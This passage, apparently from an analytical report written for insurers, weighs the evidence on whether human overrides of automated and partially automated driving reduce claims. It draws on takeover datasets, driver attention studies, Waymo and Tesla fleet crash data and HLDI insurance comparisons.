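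A driver who handles the situation well can produce the same result. Suppose the driver behind the lorry takes over at 4 seconds and immediately brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. The car stops closing on the lorry after five seconds, with 15 metres to spare. But its time-to-collision first dips to about 3.9 seconds, so this takeover would count among the 78.5%. For time-to-collision to rise from the start, the driver would have to brake immediately at more than 2.5 metres per second squared (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap). Drivers also need a moment to build up pressure on the pedal.

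The choice of cases also raises the percentage. Counting only cars that were still closing at disengagement, when the conflict was unresolved, leaves out many takeovers in which the danger was already easing. The share was 62.5% across all 3,827 takeovers that Wang and Zhou could compare in this way.

The larger difficulty is that nobody sees what the system would have done without the override. If it was about to brake as hard as the driver did, the override changed nothing. If it would have held its speed, the car would have hit the lorry four seconds later, and the override prevented a claim. The recording is identical in both cases, and Wang and Zhou accept that they can't tell from their data which one occurred.

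As a partial substitute, the researchers compared the system with a typical human driver instead of with itself. They fitted a model of average braking behavior to 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and kept following the same vehicle. For moments before a takeover, they then simulated how this average driver would have behaved over one second, starting from the same speed and gap as the real car. They measured danger by looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of time-to-collision. For each 0.01 per second by which the real car's looming exceeded the simulated driver's, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%.

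Drivers tend to step in when the car closes on traffic faster than a person would let it. This makes it less likely that they intervene at random, but a system that brakes later than a human may still brake in time. The new measure improved prediction only slightly, raising the score from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The best hints of real system failure come from 749 cases that Wang and Zhou selected for low safety margins, unusual movement or a strong driver response. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the vehicle was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the logged data. Either the detection or the recording had gone wrong, and the logs do not show which. After takeover, 40% of the rapid-closing cases had a time-to-collision below 2 seconds, and in 17% the car slowed at more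 than 5 metres per second squared. Braking that hard raises the risk of a collision from behind, which would be part of *u*, but the camera faces forward and does not show the traffic behind the car.

### Attention over the first month

A forward-facing camera also doesn't show what the driver was doing beforehand, which affects *s*, the share of claims that the driver prevents. Researchers at IIHS and MIT have therefore filmed drivers inside the car. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, to 29 volunteers around Boston for four weeks each. Volvo dealers updated Pilot Assist's software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups, one for each version. The *Journal of Safety Research* published the results in 2025.

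The table shows the share of driving time on motorways and similar roads that each group spent on tasks needing both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen or eating.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
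| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have started out careful and then relaxed, which fits the usual account of complacency, but the last column should make an underwriter cautious. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. In weeks 3 and 4, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only in Group B. Group C used the system far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers also did more motorway driving and had training that stressed the system's benefits, so the software update may have had no effect.

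Touchscreen data show a similar pattern. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel et al., 2022) found that the odds of a long glance at the screen were about 3.6 times as high with speed and steering automated as in manual driving. By contrast, drivers in the experimental part of the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* had a higher mental workload under Level 2 automation, and the researchers suggest that they may have been paying more attention to the road. As in the takeover experiments, though, these drivers may have been more careful because they knew they were being tested.

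More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes, since drivers choose when to switch the system on and when to look away, and many presumably do both on quiet stretches of road. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can have a safety benefit but may also enable distraction and risky behaviour. These trials lasted only four weeks, too short to show whether distraction would level off or keep growing over the year that an insurer covers the car.

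### Do reminders restore attention?

Carmakers try to raise *s* by monitoring drivers and reminding them to pay attention when their attention seems to lapse. Some systems track the driver's eyes or head with a camera, and others sense hands on the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, the reminders usually escalate, and some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

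Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied these reminders using MIT-AVT recordings of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot relied on a steering-wheel sensor and issued 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles. Nearly all of them ended at the first stage, a purely visual alert on the central screen.

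After the reminders, drivers kept their hands on the wheel more but did not watch the road more. They had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert and 35% in the ten seconds after it. They looked at the road 77% of the time before the alert, 74% afterwards, and only 56% during it, because the alert drew their eyes to the screen. In about half of these cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so many drivers had been largely following Tesla's rules.

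Drivers also learned from the reminders over the month, letting their attention lapse more often but allowing fewer lapses to continue. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Because every car had the reminders, the study can't show how attentive these drivers would have been without them, and the reminders may have prevented a steeper decline in attention.

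Lockouts were rarer and more concentrated, with four drivers accounting for all 16 and one of them for 12. The weekly number fell from nine to one, which suggests that losing the system deters drivers more than a flashing icon does, although one person's behaviour accounts for most of the trend. An insurer with these records might learn more from a driver's lockouts than from the average number of alerts, because a few people seem to account for most of the prolonged inattention. However, the study did not link lockouts to crashes.

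The design of the alert probably matters as well. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, examined what drivers did when a hands-free system switched itself off. The drivers seemed to look for information about what had happened, and the researchers suggest that better displays could help them recover faster. Another approach is to keep drivers involved by letting them make small steering corrections without switching the system off. In the survey behind IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are survey answers, which are weaker evidence than film of people driving.

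IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial driving automation systems in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must, among other things, monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position and use several types of alert that escalate, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that none of the first 14 systems was rated good. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems were marginal and 11 were poor.

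The ratings let underwriters compare safeguards consistently, but they leave out how well the car drives, an objection Mercedes-Benz raised in Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*. A car with weak monitoring and few failures could cost less to insure than one with strong monitoring and many failures. Before giving a discount for a good rating, an insurer would want evidence that better-rated cars have fewer claims after accounting for driver, mileage and model.

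### Volunteers and near misses

All these drivers volunteered, and some are unusual in other ways. Wang and Zhou recorded every ADAS-TO clip with equipment based on openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that enthusiasts add to their own cars. In about two-thirds of the clips, a factory system was driving and the equipment only kept the log, but the owner had still chosen to install it. The BATON volunteers used similar devices, and most of their recordings were already public. One configuration of the assistance software accounts for 96% of the times BATON drivers switched automation on or off. Drivers who use such equipment may know their system's weaknesses better than the average policyholder, which would raise *s*, or they may trust it more.

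A collection of takeovers includes the times drivers intervened but not the times they should have and didn't, and adding more volunteers would not fill that gap. Without the missed cases, nobody can calculate how often drivers intervene when they need to. ADAS-TO also lacks the continuous mileage needed to work out how often takeovers happen.

Researchers count near misses because crashes are too rare to study in samples of this size. Of the 3,662 takeovers in ADAS-TO with a usable time-to-collision reading, 142, or about 4%, had a reading below 2 seconds. To calculate a loss cost from this, an insurer would need to know how many such moments lead to one claim and what the claim costs. The ratio of near misses to claims in manual driving may not apply to takeovers, because a driver who has just taken control and is already braking is probably less likely to crash at 2 seconds than one who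 is looking at a phone.

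## Fleets run with and without a human at the wheel

Waymo has published insurance claims data for its cars both with and without a safety driver. The difference between the two claim rates is a closer measure of the value of an override than any takeover study can provide.

### One fleet driven three ways

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, counted liability claims against Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Phoenix from January 2018 to August 2023. Half of the team worked for Swiss Re and half for Waymo. They included only claims that had led to a liability payment or probably would, which excluded crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

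Waymo used its cars in three modes during those years. To collect data, employees drove some of the miles with the automation off. On most of the others, the system drove while a safety driver watched. The rest were driverless.

| Mode | Miles (millions) | Property damage claims per million miles | Ordinary drivers | Bodily injury claims per million miles | Ordinary drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
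| Trained human driving | 14.4 | 2.22 | 3.34 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| System with safety driver | 35.2 | 0.17 | 3.17 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Driverless | 3.9 | 0.78 | 3.26 | 0 | 1.11 |

The figures for ordinary drivers come from Swiss Re's data on private cars between 2016 and 2021, which cover more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles. The researchers used only cars registered in the postcodes where Waymo operated. Insurers record exposure in years, so the researchers converted it to miles using each state's average annual mileage. They then weighted the two cities to match Waymo's mileage in each mode, so the baseline changes slightly from row to row. The baseline includes motorway driving, which Waymo mostly avoided, because the claims data do not record where a crash happened.

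When Waymo's trained employees drove by themselves, they had a third fewer property damage claims than ordinary drivers. When the system drove and an employee supervised, the rate fell to one-thirteenth of that. That drop reflects both the software and the supervision. The last two rows bear on the supervisor alone, and there the driverless cars had more than four times the property damage claim rate of the supervised ones.

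### The five-second rule

When a safety driver takes over just before impact, someone has to decide whether to count the crash as supervised automation or manual driving. Di Lillo and colleagues counted it as supervised automation if the system had been engaged at any point in the previous five seconds, even if the human's manoeuvre may have caused the crash. They also did not count a crash as manual if the system had put the car in the situation that led to it.

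This rule suits an insurer because the claim rate with a human should include both failed rescues and the claims that interventions cause (*u*). Counting only crashes in which the system was still on at impact would have attributed every failed rescue to manual driving and made supervision look better than it was. The rule still leaves a small gap. If a safety driver takes over without good reason and hits something six seconds later, the claim is counted under manual driving, although it belongs in *u*.

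### What nine claims can show

The rates are less precise than they look because they are based on few claims. Multiplying them by the mileage gives about 32 property damage claims in manual driving, 6 under supervision and 3 in driverless operation. For injury claims, the figures are about 8, 3 and 0.

Driverless miles made up 9.9% of the miles that the system drove. If the true claim rates for driverless and supervised miles were equal, each of the nine property damage claims would have had a 9.9% chance of falling in the driverless miles, and three or more would have done so about 5% of the time. This suggests a difference, but a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.7 to 21, so the driverless cars could have had a slightly lower claim rate than the supervised ones or a much higher one.

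The injury claims give an insurer even less evidence of a difference between supervised and driverless operation. If the rates were equal, there would be a 73% chance that all three claims fell in the supervised miles. Di Lillo and colleagues compared each mode with ordinary drivers but did not test the two modes against each other. By their standard, which requires that the confidence intervals don't overlap, the modes did not differ significantly on either type of cover.

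Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes a follow-up covering 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from ordinary drivers. Jang later used the same counts for pricing. Compared with drivers of newer cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

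With these counts, the gap between the two modes shrinks. The driverless property damage rate is 0.36 per million miles, about twice the supervised rate of 0.17, down from more than four times. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 7. The injury rates are nearly identical, at 0.08 driverless and 0.09 supervised, but both driverless injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, so that comparison could change.

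The 25.3 million miles almost certainly include the first 3.9 million, so the later study is not independent of the earlier one. If the three early claims are among the nine, the new miles produced six claims in about 21.4 million miles, or 0.28 per million. The new miles alone are even weaker evidence of a difference from the supervised rate, because a split in claims at least that uneven would occur by chance 28% of the time.

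Suppose nevertheless that the difference between 0.36 and 0.17 is real. If *f* is 0.36, a safety driver who caused no claims would have to prevent about half of the system's claims to bring the rate down to 0.17. If interventions caused 0.05 claims per million miles, the driver would have to prevent about two-thirds. A trained person whose whole job is to watch could plausibly do either.

However, the saving is small in absolute terms. At an average of 20 mph, driving a million miles takes 50,000 hours, so the fleet would pay for about 270,000 hours of supervision to prevent one property damage claim. Lower claims costs could not justify that expense for software this good. A safety driver makes financial sense when the software is untested and *f* may be far higher.

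Confirming a difference of this size would take nearly 120 million miles in each mode at the usual statistical standards. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's cars have now driven over 200 million miles autonomously. There is not enough data on supervised driving, because the published claims figures for that mode stop in August 2023.

### Other differences between the two kinds of miles

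More claims data alone would not show whether safety drivers reduce risk, because Waymo did not assign them at random. The supervised miles go back to 2018, while about three-quarters of the first 3.9 million driverless miles date from 2023, judging by the annual totals in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results on Waymo. So the driverless cars generally ran newer software, and probably drove in areas where Waymo already trusted the system.

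Both of these differences should make driverless operation look safer than it would in a fair comparison. Its property damage rate was still higher, which is a reason to take the gap a little more seriously than the statistics alone would justify. But Waymo was quick to learn from its failures, so the driverless rate from 2023 may be higher than the present software's rate would be without a supervisor.

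The mix of cities also affects the comparison. In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's driverless cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Di Lillo and colleagues adjusted the baseline for ordinary drivers to reflect the mix of cities, but did not adjust Waymo's own rates. The resulting baselines for supervised and driverless operation differ by only 3%, so city mix is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in the first study. The later study added Los Angeles and Austin, which the published supervised figures do not cover. Neither adjustment accounts for routes or times of day within a city.

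Waymo had a commercial interest in showing that its cars beat human drivers, and it supplied the claims and mileage data as well as half of the researchers. This matters less for the finding that its cars had more claims without a safety driver than with one, because that result hardly helps a company that is trying to remove safety drivers. The more practical problem is that outsiders cannot break the claims down by software version or route.

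### Crash counts without supervised mileage

Waymo has more police-reportable crashes than liability claims. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car that a human had been driving, which left 736.

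They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 89 of them Waymo's. In driverless operation, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS announced this 68% reduction in July 2026.

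Waymo's other 25 crashes have no published mileage. The supervised crash rate would equal the driverless one if Waymo had driven about 20 million supervised miles in those three and a half years, and would be lower if it had driven more. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location and by whether a human supervised, which would supply the missing figures for every company.

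The crashes can still be compared without mileage data, by looking at what the Waymo car did. It was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 driverless crashes but only 1 of the 25 supervised ones. The researchers judged it a likely or possible main contributor in 10 of the driverless crashes and none of the supervised ones. If supervision made no difference to who was to blame, all ten would fall in the driverless group only about 3% of the time.

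This fits the idea that safety drivers catch the system's own mistakes but can do little about other people's. A safety driver makes no difference when a lorry hits a stationary car from behind, for example. A liability insurer cares mostly about crashes caused by the vehicles it insures, so it would gain more from supervision than the total number of crashes suggests.

The coding favours supervision, though. Teoh and colleagues included crashes in which a safety driver had just taken over to avoid an imminent collision but excluded those in which a human had been driving for longer, which could have removed some crashes caused by unnecessary takeovers. The result is also less clear across all companies. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 17 of 105 driverless crashes and 4 of 53 crashes with a driver aboard, a difference that chance could easily produce.

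### Sideswipes after a takeover

NHTSA analysts have sorted similar reports by whether the system was on at the moment of impact. Espeland's (2026) *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* covered 1,437 light-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a Level 4 or higher system had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The table shows how often the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle.

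| Crash type | Driverless | Safety driver aboard, system engaged | Safety driver had intentionally disengaged the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 8 of 242 | 1 of 30 | 8 of 24 |
| Backing | 5 of 168 | 1 of 19 | 2 of 8 |

The automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in a third of the sideswipes that followed an intentional disengagement, compared with about 3% of those that occurred while the system was in control. Frontal crashes have a similar pattern. Parked vehicles were involved in 4 of the 10 that followed an intentional disengagement and 3 of the 106 driverless ones. These figures alone do not establish that humans steer into things the software would have avoided.

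The conclusion doesn't follow, because safety drivers tend to take over when a collision is already likely. Suppose a system is about to sideswipe a neighbouring car on 1,000 occasions. Its safety drivers take over every time and prevent 992 crashes, but react too late in the other eight cases. NHTSA would receive eight reports of a collision after a disengagement. Now suppose drivers take over 1,000 times for no good reason and hit a neighbouring car in eight of them. NHTSA would receive the same eight reports, even though supervision prevented 992 crashes in the first case and caused eight in the second.

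The column for crashes with the system engaged has the opposite selection bias. An attentive driver usually takes over when the car is about to hit something, so the column includes few crashes in which the automated car hit something. It mostly contains crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the safety driver had no time or no reason to act.

Across all crashes with a safety driver, regardless of what the driver did, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 16% of sideswipes (10 of 61, including seven crashes in which the system was off for some other reason). That is still well above the 3% for driverless vehicles, which is the opposite of the pattern in the IIHS data. Unlike the IIHS data, NHTSA's data include minor contacts and crashes that happened up to 30 seconds after the system was last engaged. Most of a driver's mistakes after a takeover probably cause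 scrapes that nobody would report to the police.

The percentage of crashes in which an automated car hits another vehicle also depends on how often other vehicles hit the automated car. In about a quarter of the crashes where another vehicle sideswiped a driverless car, the car was picking up a passenger, and some of these crashes involved a passenger opening a door into traffic. None of the sideswipes of cars with a safety driver happened during a pick-up. Driverless cars were doing more taxi work, which gave other vehicles more opportunities to hit them and so lowered the percentage of crashes in which they did the hitting. Depending on how adjusters divide the blame for an opened door, the extra taxi work could also have added liability claims to Waymo's driverless record that had nothing to do with the absence of a safety driver.

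Finally, the groups come mostly from different years. Driverless cars accounted for 5% of the crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025, so the comparison is mostly between older supervised software and newer driverless software. Espeland says that the figures are descriptive and that NHTSA is making no safety claims. An insurer should treat them as descriptive too, and read the individual accounts before assigning any of these crashes to *u*.

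### Simulating what the system would have done

Waymo uses counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened after a disengagement if the safety driver had not intervened. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to 6.1 million supervised miles in Phoenix in 2019.

The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, and the sensor data recorded up to then. Waymo runs the software version the car was using that day and calculates the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. It then checks whether that path would have overlapped with the recorded path of another vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.

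An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash, because other people react to what the car does. In one example, the system slows down for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never needs to slow down. If the simulation left out the takeover but replayed the following car's recorded path, that car would hit the back of the slowing Waymo car, and the safety driver would get credit for preventing a crash that was never likely. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a human driver would brake or swerve after a realistic delay. If contact still occurs, the team estimates its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

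Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements, but in 27 cases the car would have touched something if the safety driver had not stepped in. Another 19 real contacts happened with a safety driver aboard, and two of these would have been worse without the intervention. In the loss model's terms, the system alone would have had 46 contacts, or 7.5 per million miles, and the safety drivers prevented 59% of them.

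That percentage varied greatly by type of crash, as the table shows.

| Type of contact | Happened and the safety driver made no difference | Safety driver prevented or softened |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 13 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

Safety drivers could rarely stop someone from running into the back of the car, but they avoided nearly all the simulated crashes at junctions. They also helped more often in serious cases, preventing or softening 13 of the 16 contacts that carried at least a 10% risk of injury, compared with 16 of the 30 milder ones. So the intervention would have reduced the cost of crashes more than their number.

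Much of that saving would have gone to other insurers. In nearly all of the contacts, including the eight most severe, another road user had broken a rule or made another error. Four of those eight involved vehicles pulling out or turning without giving way. Waymo's liability insurer would have paid little or nothing for many of the contacts. Waymo itself would have benefited from less damage to its own cars and less risk to its passengers. Insurers should therefore not price liability cover directly from a value of *s* taken from all contacts.

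The simulation depends on assumptions that outsiders can't check, because Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary. Each model also gives only one response to a given situation, though a real driver might brake promptly or be looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated crashes would not have happened and that some of the disengagements they judged harmless could have ended in a crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a companion paper, describes how the company uses test-track driving for checks such as whether a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one. It also rejects relying on simulation alone, or on real driving alone, to decide whether a system is ready for the road.

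The safety drivers were also unusual. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn against treating these drivers' performance as typical of human drivers. Because their only task was to watch, their performance is also a poor guide to how well the owner of a Level 2 car would supervise it on the way to work.

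Waymo mainly used the method to find crashes that safety drivers had prevented, but it could equally find those they had caused. The analyst would replay each crash that followed a disengagement and check whether the software would have avoided it. Doing this for NHTSA's eight sideswipes would show in which ones the safety driver intervened too late and in which ones the driver caused the crash. The 2019 data describe no contact caused by a safety driver. Even if there were none, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.5 per million miles. There were at least 27,000 disengagements, so if safety drivers had caused a contact in one of every 10,000, they would have caused about three, compared with the 27 they prevented.

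### Tesla with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis offer a more recent but less reliable comparison. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat. From there, the monitor could stop the car but not steer it, and so had less control than a safety driver at the wheel.

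The reported crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis hardly changed during the early months. They had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles by November 2025, or about 18 per million miles. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) used NHTSA data to put the total at 14 by January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles. Electrek had pointed out the previous autumn that nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes the monitors were preventing.

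Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 in driverless operation. The driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles through September, so it had about 12 crashes per million miles. On these figures, the crash rate fell by about a third after the monitors were removed.

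The fall may not be real. With so few crashes, it could easily be chance, and the mileage with monitors is uncertain. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports 2.4 million cumulative paid miles by the end of June 2026. Subtracting the 380,000 driverless miles that Tesla announced in July leaves about 2 million with someone aboard. Nineteen crashes in 2 million miles is 9.5 per million, which would reverse the comparison and make the monitored cars safer than the driverless ones. But the total may include rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla has to keep a human driver, and so may overstate the monitors' mileage.

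Most of these crashes were also very minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives a median speed before impact of 1 mph across all 43 reports. NHTSA lists Tesla's test cars with a human at the wheel in a separate file for Level 2 systems, along with privately owned Teslas. An insurer who relied on the robotaxi file alone would miss four crashes of Tesla's new Cybercab in September 2026, including one at 53 mph.

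Tesla's own statements use narrower definitions. In July 2026 the company announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Motorhead's count, Tesla had reported three driverless crashes in May and three more in June. In October it claimed that its robotaxis had injured nobody in 3.1 million driverless miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that this claim covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. The rule sensibly excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi. But it would also exclude an injury in a crash where a robotaxi braked for no reason and the car behind hit it, even though Tesla might well be liable.

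None of these announcements gives a matching figure for monitored cars. When Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, Kothari could not determine whether the total included supervised driving.

The Tesla reports are more informative about remote interventions. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, two of them with a safety monitor aboard. Three of the five occurred after 22 January. Over nearly 2 million driverless miles, that suggests a *u* of about 1.5 reportable crashes per million miles, although insurance claims would be fewer. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* gives impact speeds for four of the five, ranging from 0.4 to 9 mph.

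In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. Without the operator, it would probably have stayed there, blocking the road. Tesla withholds its intervention counts, so an insurer can't tell whether operators hit something once in ten attempts to free a car or once in ten thousand.

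## Insurance claims for cars with partial automation

Privately owned cars with partial automation produce far more insurance claims than robotaxis do. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, pools claims data from US insurers and compares cars that have a feature with similar cars that lack it. These comparisons can show whether insurers pay less for a car that has the system, but they can't isolate the value of the driver's override.

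### How HLDI compares claims

HLDI collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to IIHS (2024). Buyers of the same model often choose different options, and manufacturers tell HLDI which features each car has. HLDI counts claims per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for a year or two cars insured for six months each.

HLDI uses a regression model to estimate each feature's effect while holding other factors constant, including the car's model and year, the state, the number of vehicles per square mile, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. Without these adjustments, a comparison would mislead if, for example, older drivers bought a feature more often. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) warns that people who pay extra for these features may differ from other buyers in ways that insurers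 don't record, and the model can't adjust for those differences.

HLDI analyses each type of cover separately, including the two liability covers and collision cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own car. When a driver hits the car ahead, the damage to that car leads to a property damage liability claim, so a system that prevents such crashes should reduce those claims most clearly.

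### BMW and Nissan

BMW sold its front crash prevention features in packages that built on one another. The 2021 study covered about 8 million insured vehicle years of BMW and Mini cars, including roughly 160,000 from cars with partial automation. The table shows how claim frequency differed from that of cars with none of these features.

| Package | Property damage liability | Bodily injury liability | Collision |
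|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking and warnings | −12.8% | −18.9% | −7.0% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% | −25.9% | −6.7% |
| The same plus lane centring (partial automation) | −25.0% | −31.0% | −8.6% |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring adds continuous steering. Adding lane centring barely changed the frequency of property damage claims. Compared with unequipped cars, the loss cost for these claims was 32% lower for cars with adaptive cruise control alone and 28% lower for cars with both features, but chance could easily explain the small difference between the two groups.

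The larger step, from 13% to 25%, may be due entirely to better emergency braking rather than to adaptive cruise control. Cicchino (2024) points out in *Convenience or safety system* that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which on some models worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

HLDI found similar results for the 2017–19 Nissan Rogue. Cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, reduced them further. An earlier HLDI study had associated ProPILOT with a 12% reduction, but InsuranceNewsNet reports that the study had just under 9,000 insured vehicle years of data on the system, too few for statistical significance.

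### How a real benefit could stay hidden

HLDI's records do not show whether a system was on during a crash or what kind of road the car was on. A car counts as equipped even if its owner never uses the system. The IIHS analysis of driverless Waymo cars did not have this problem, because the software was always driving.

Suppose a partial automation system is on during the driving that would otherwise produce 10% of claims, and it halves those claims. Total claims fall by only 10% × 50% = 5%. To detect a fall of that size at the usual statistical standards, an analyst would need about 6,000 claims each from cars with the system and cars without it.

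Cicchino notes that interstate highways carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Even 10% may overstate the share of crashes that partial automation could affect, because drivers use it for only some of their interstate driving. In one trial she cites, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their miles on interstates and similar roads, depending on the version. If drivers used a system for a fifth of their interstate driving and nowhere else, it could affect about 2% of all crashes, and halving those would cut the total by 1%. Insurance claims are even more concentrated at low speeds than police-reported crashes, because they include scrapes in car parks.

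Some owners rarely or never use these systems. In another study that Cicchino cites, 28% of GM vehicles with Super Cruise, a hands-free partial automation system, had never been driven with it on. In nearly half of the others, drivers used it for less than a tenth of the distance they travelled on roads where it was available.

The BMW result is also imprecise. HLDI's published intervals imply that adding lane centring to a BMW with adaptive cruise control could have changed property damage claims by anything from a 15% fall to a 16% rise. If driving with the system on would otherwise produce 10% of claims, the data are consistent with the system preventing all of those claims, which would lower the total by 10%, or doubling them, which would raise it by 10%.

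This dilution matters less to an insurer selling an ordinary annual policy. The policy covers the car whether the system is on or off, so if total claims fall by 5%, that is the right reduction to use in setting the price. An insurer that wants to charge less for automated miles needs to know what happens during those miles, which requires telemetry that separates them from manual ones.

### The same benefit on slow roads

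Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, looked for a benefit that might not have shown up in HLDI's data. She used police crash records from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 for the same BMW and Nissan models, and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She looked first at interstates and other limited-access roads.

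On those roads, Rogues with emergency braking alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without it. Rogues that also had ProPILOT had 62% fewer. By itself, this suggests that partial automation prevented about a quarter of the crashes that emergency braking did not prevent.

Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and below 37 mph ProPILOT centres the car in its lane only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system had caused the reduction, most of the reduction should have disappeared on these roads. The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the corresponding emergency feature.

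| Type of crash | Limited-access roads | Roads at 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The reductions were larger on the slow roads and were clearly statistically significant only there, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. But Rogues with ProPILOT had only 73 rear-end crashes on limited-access roads and 54 on slow ones.

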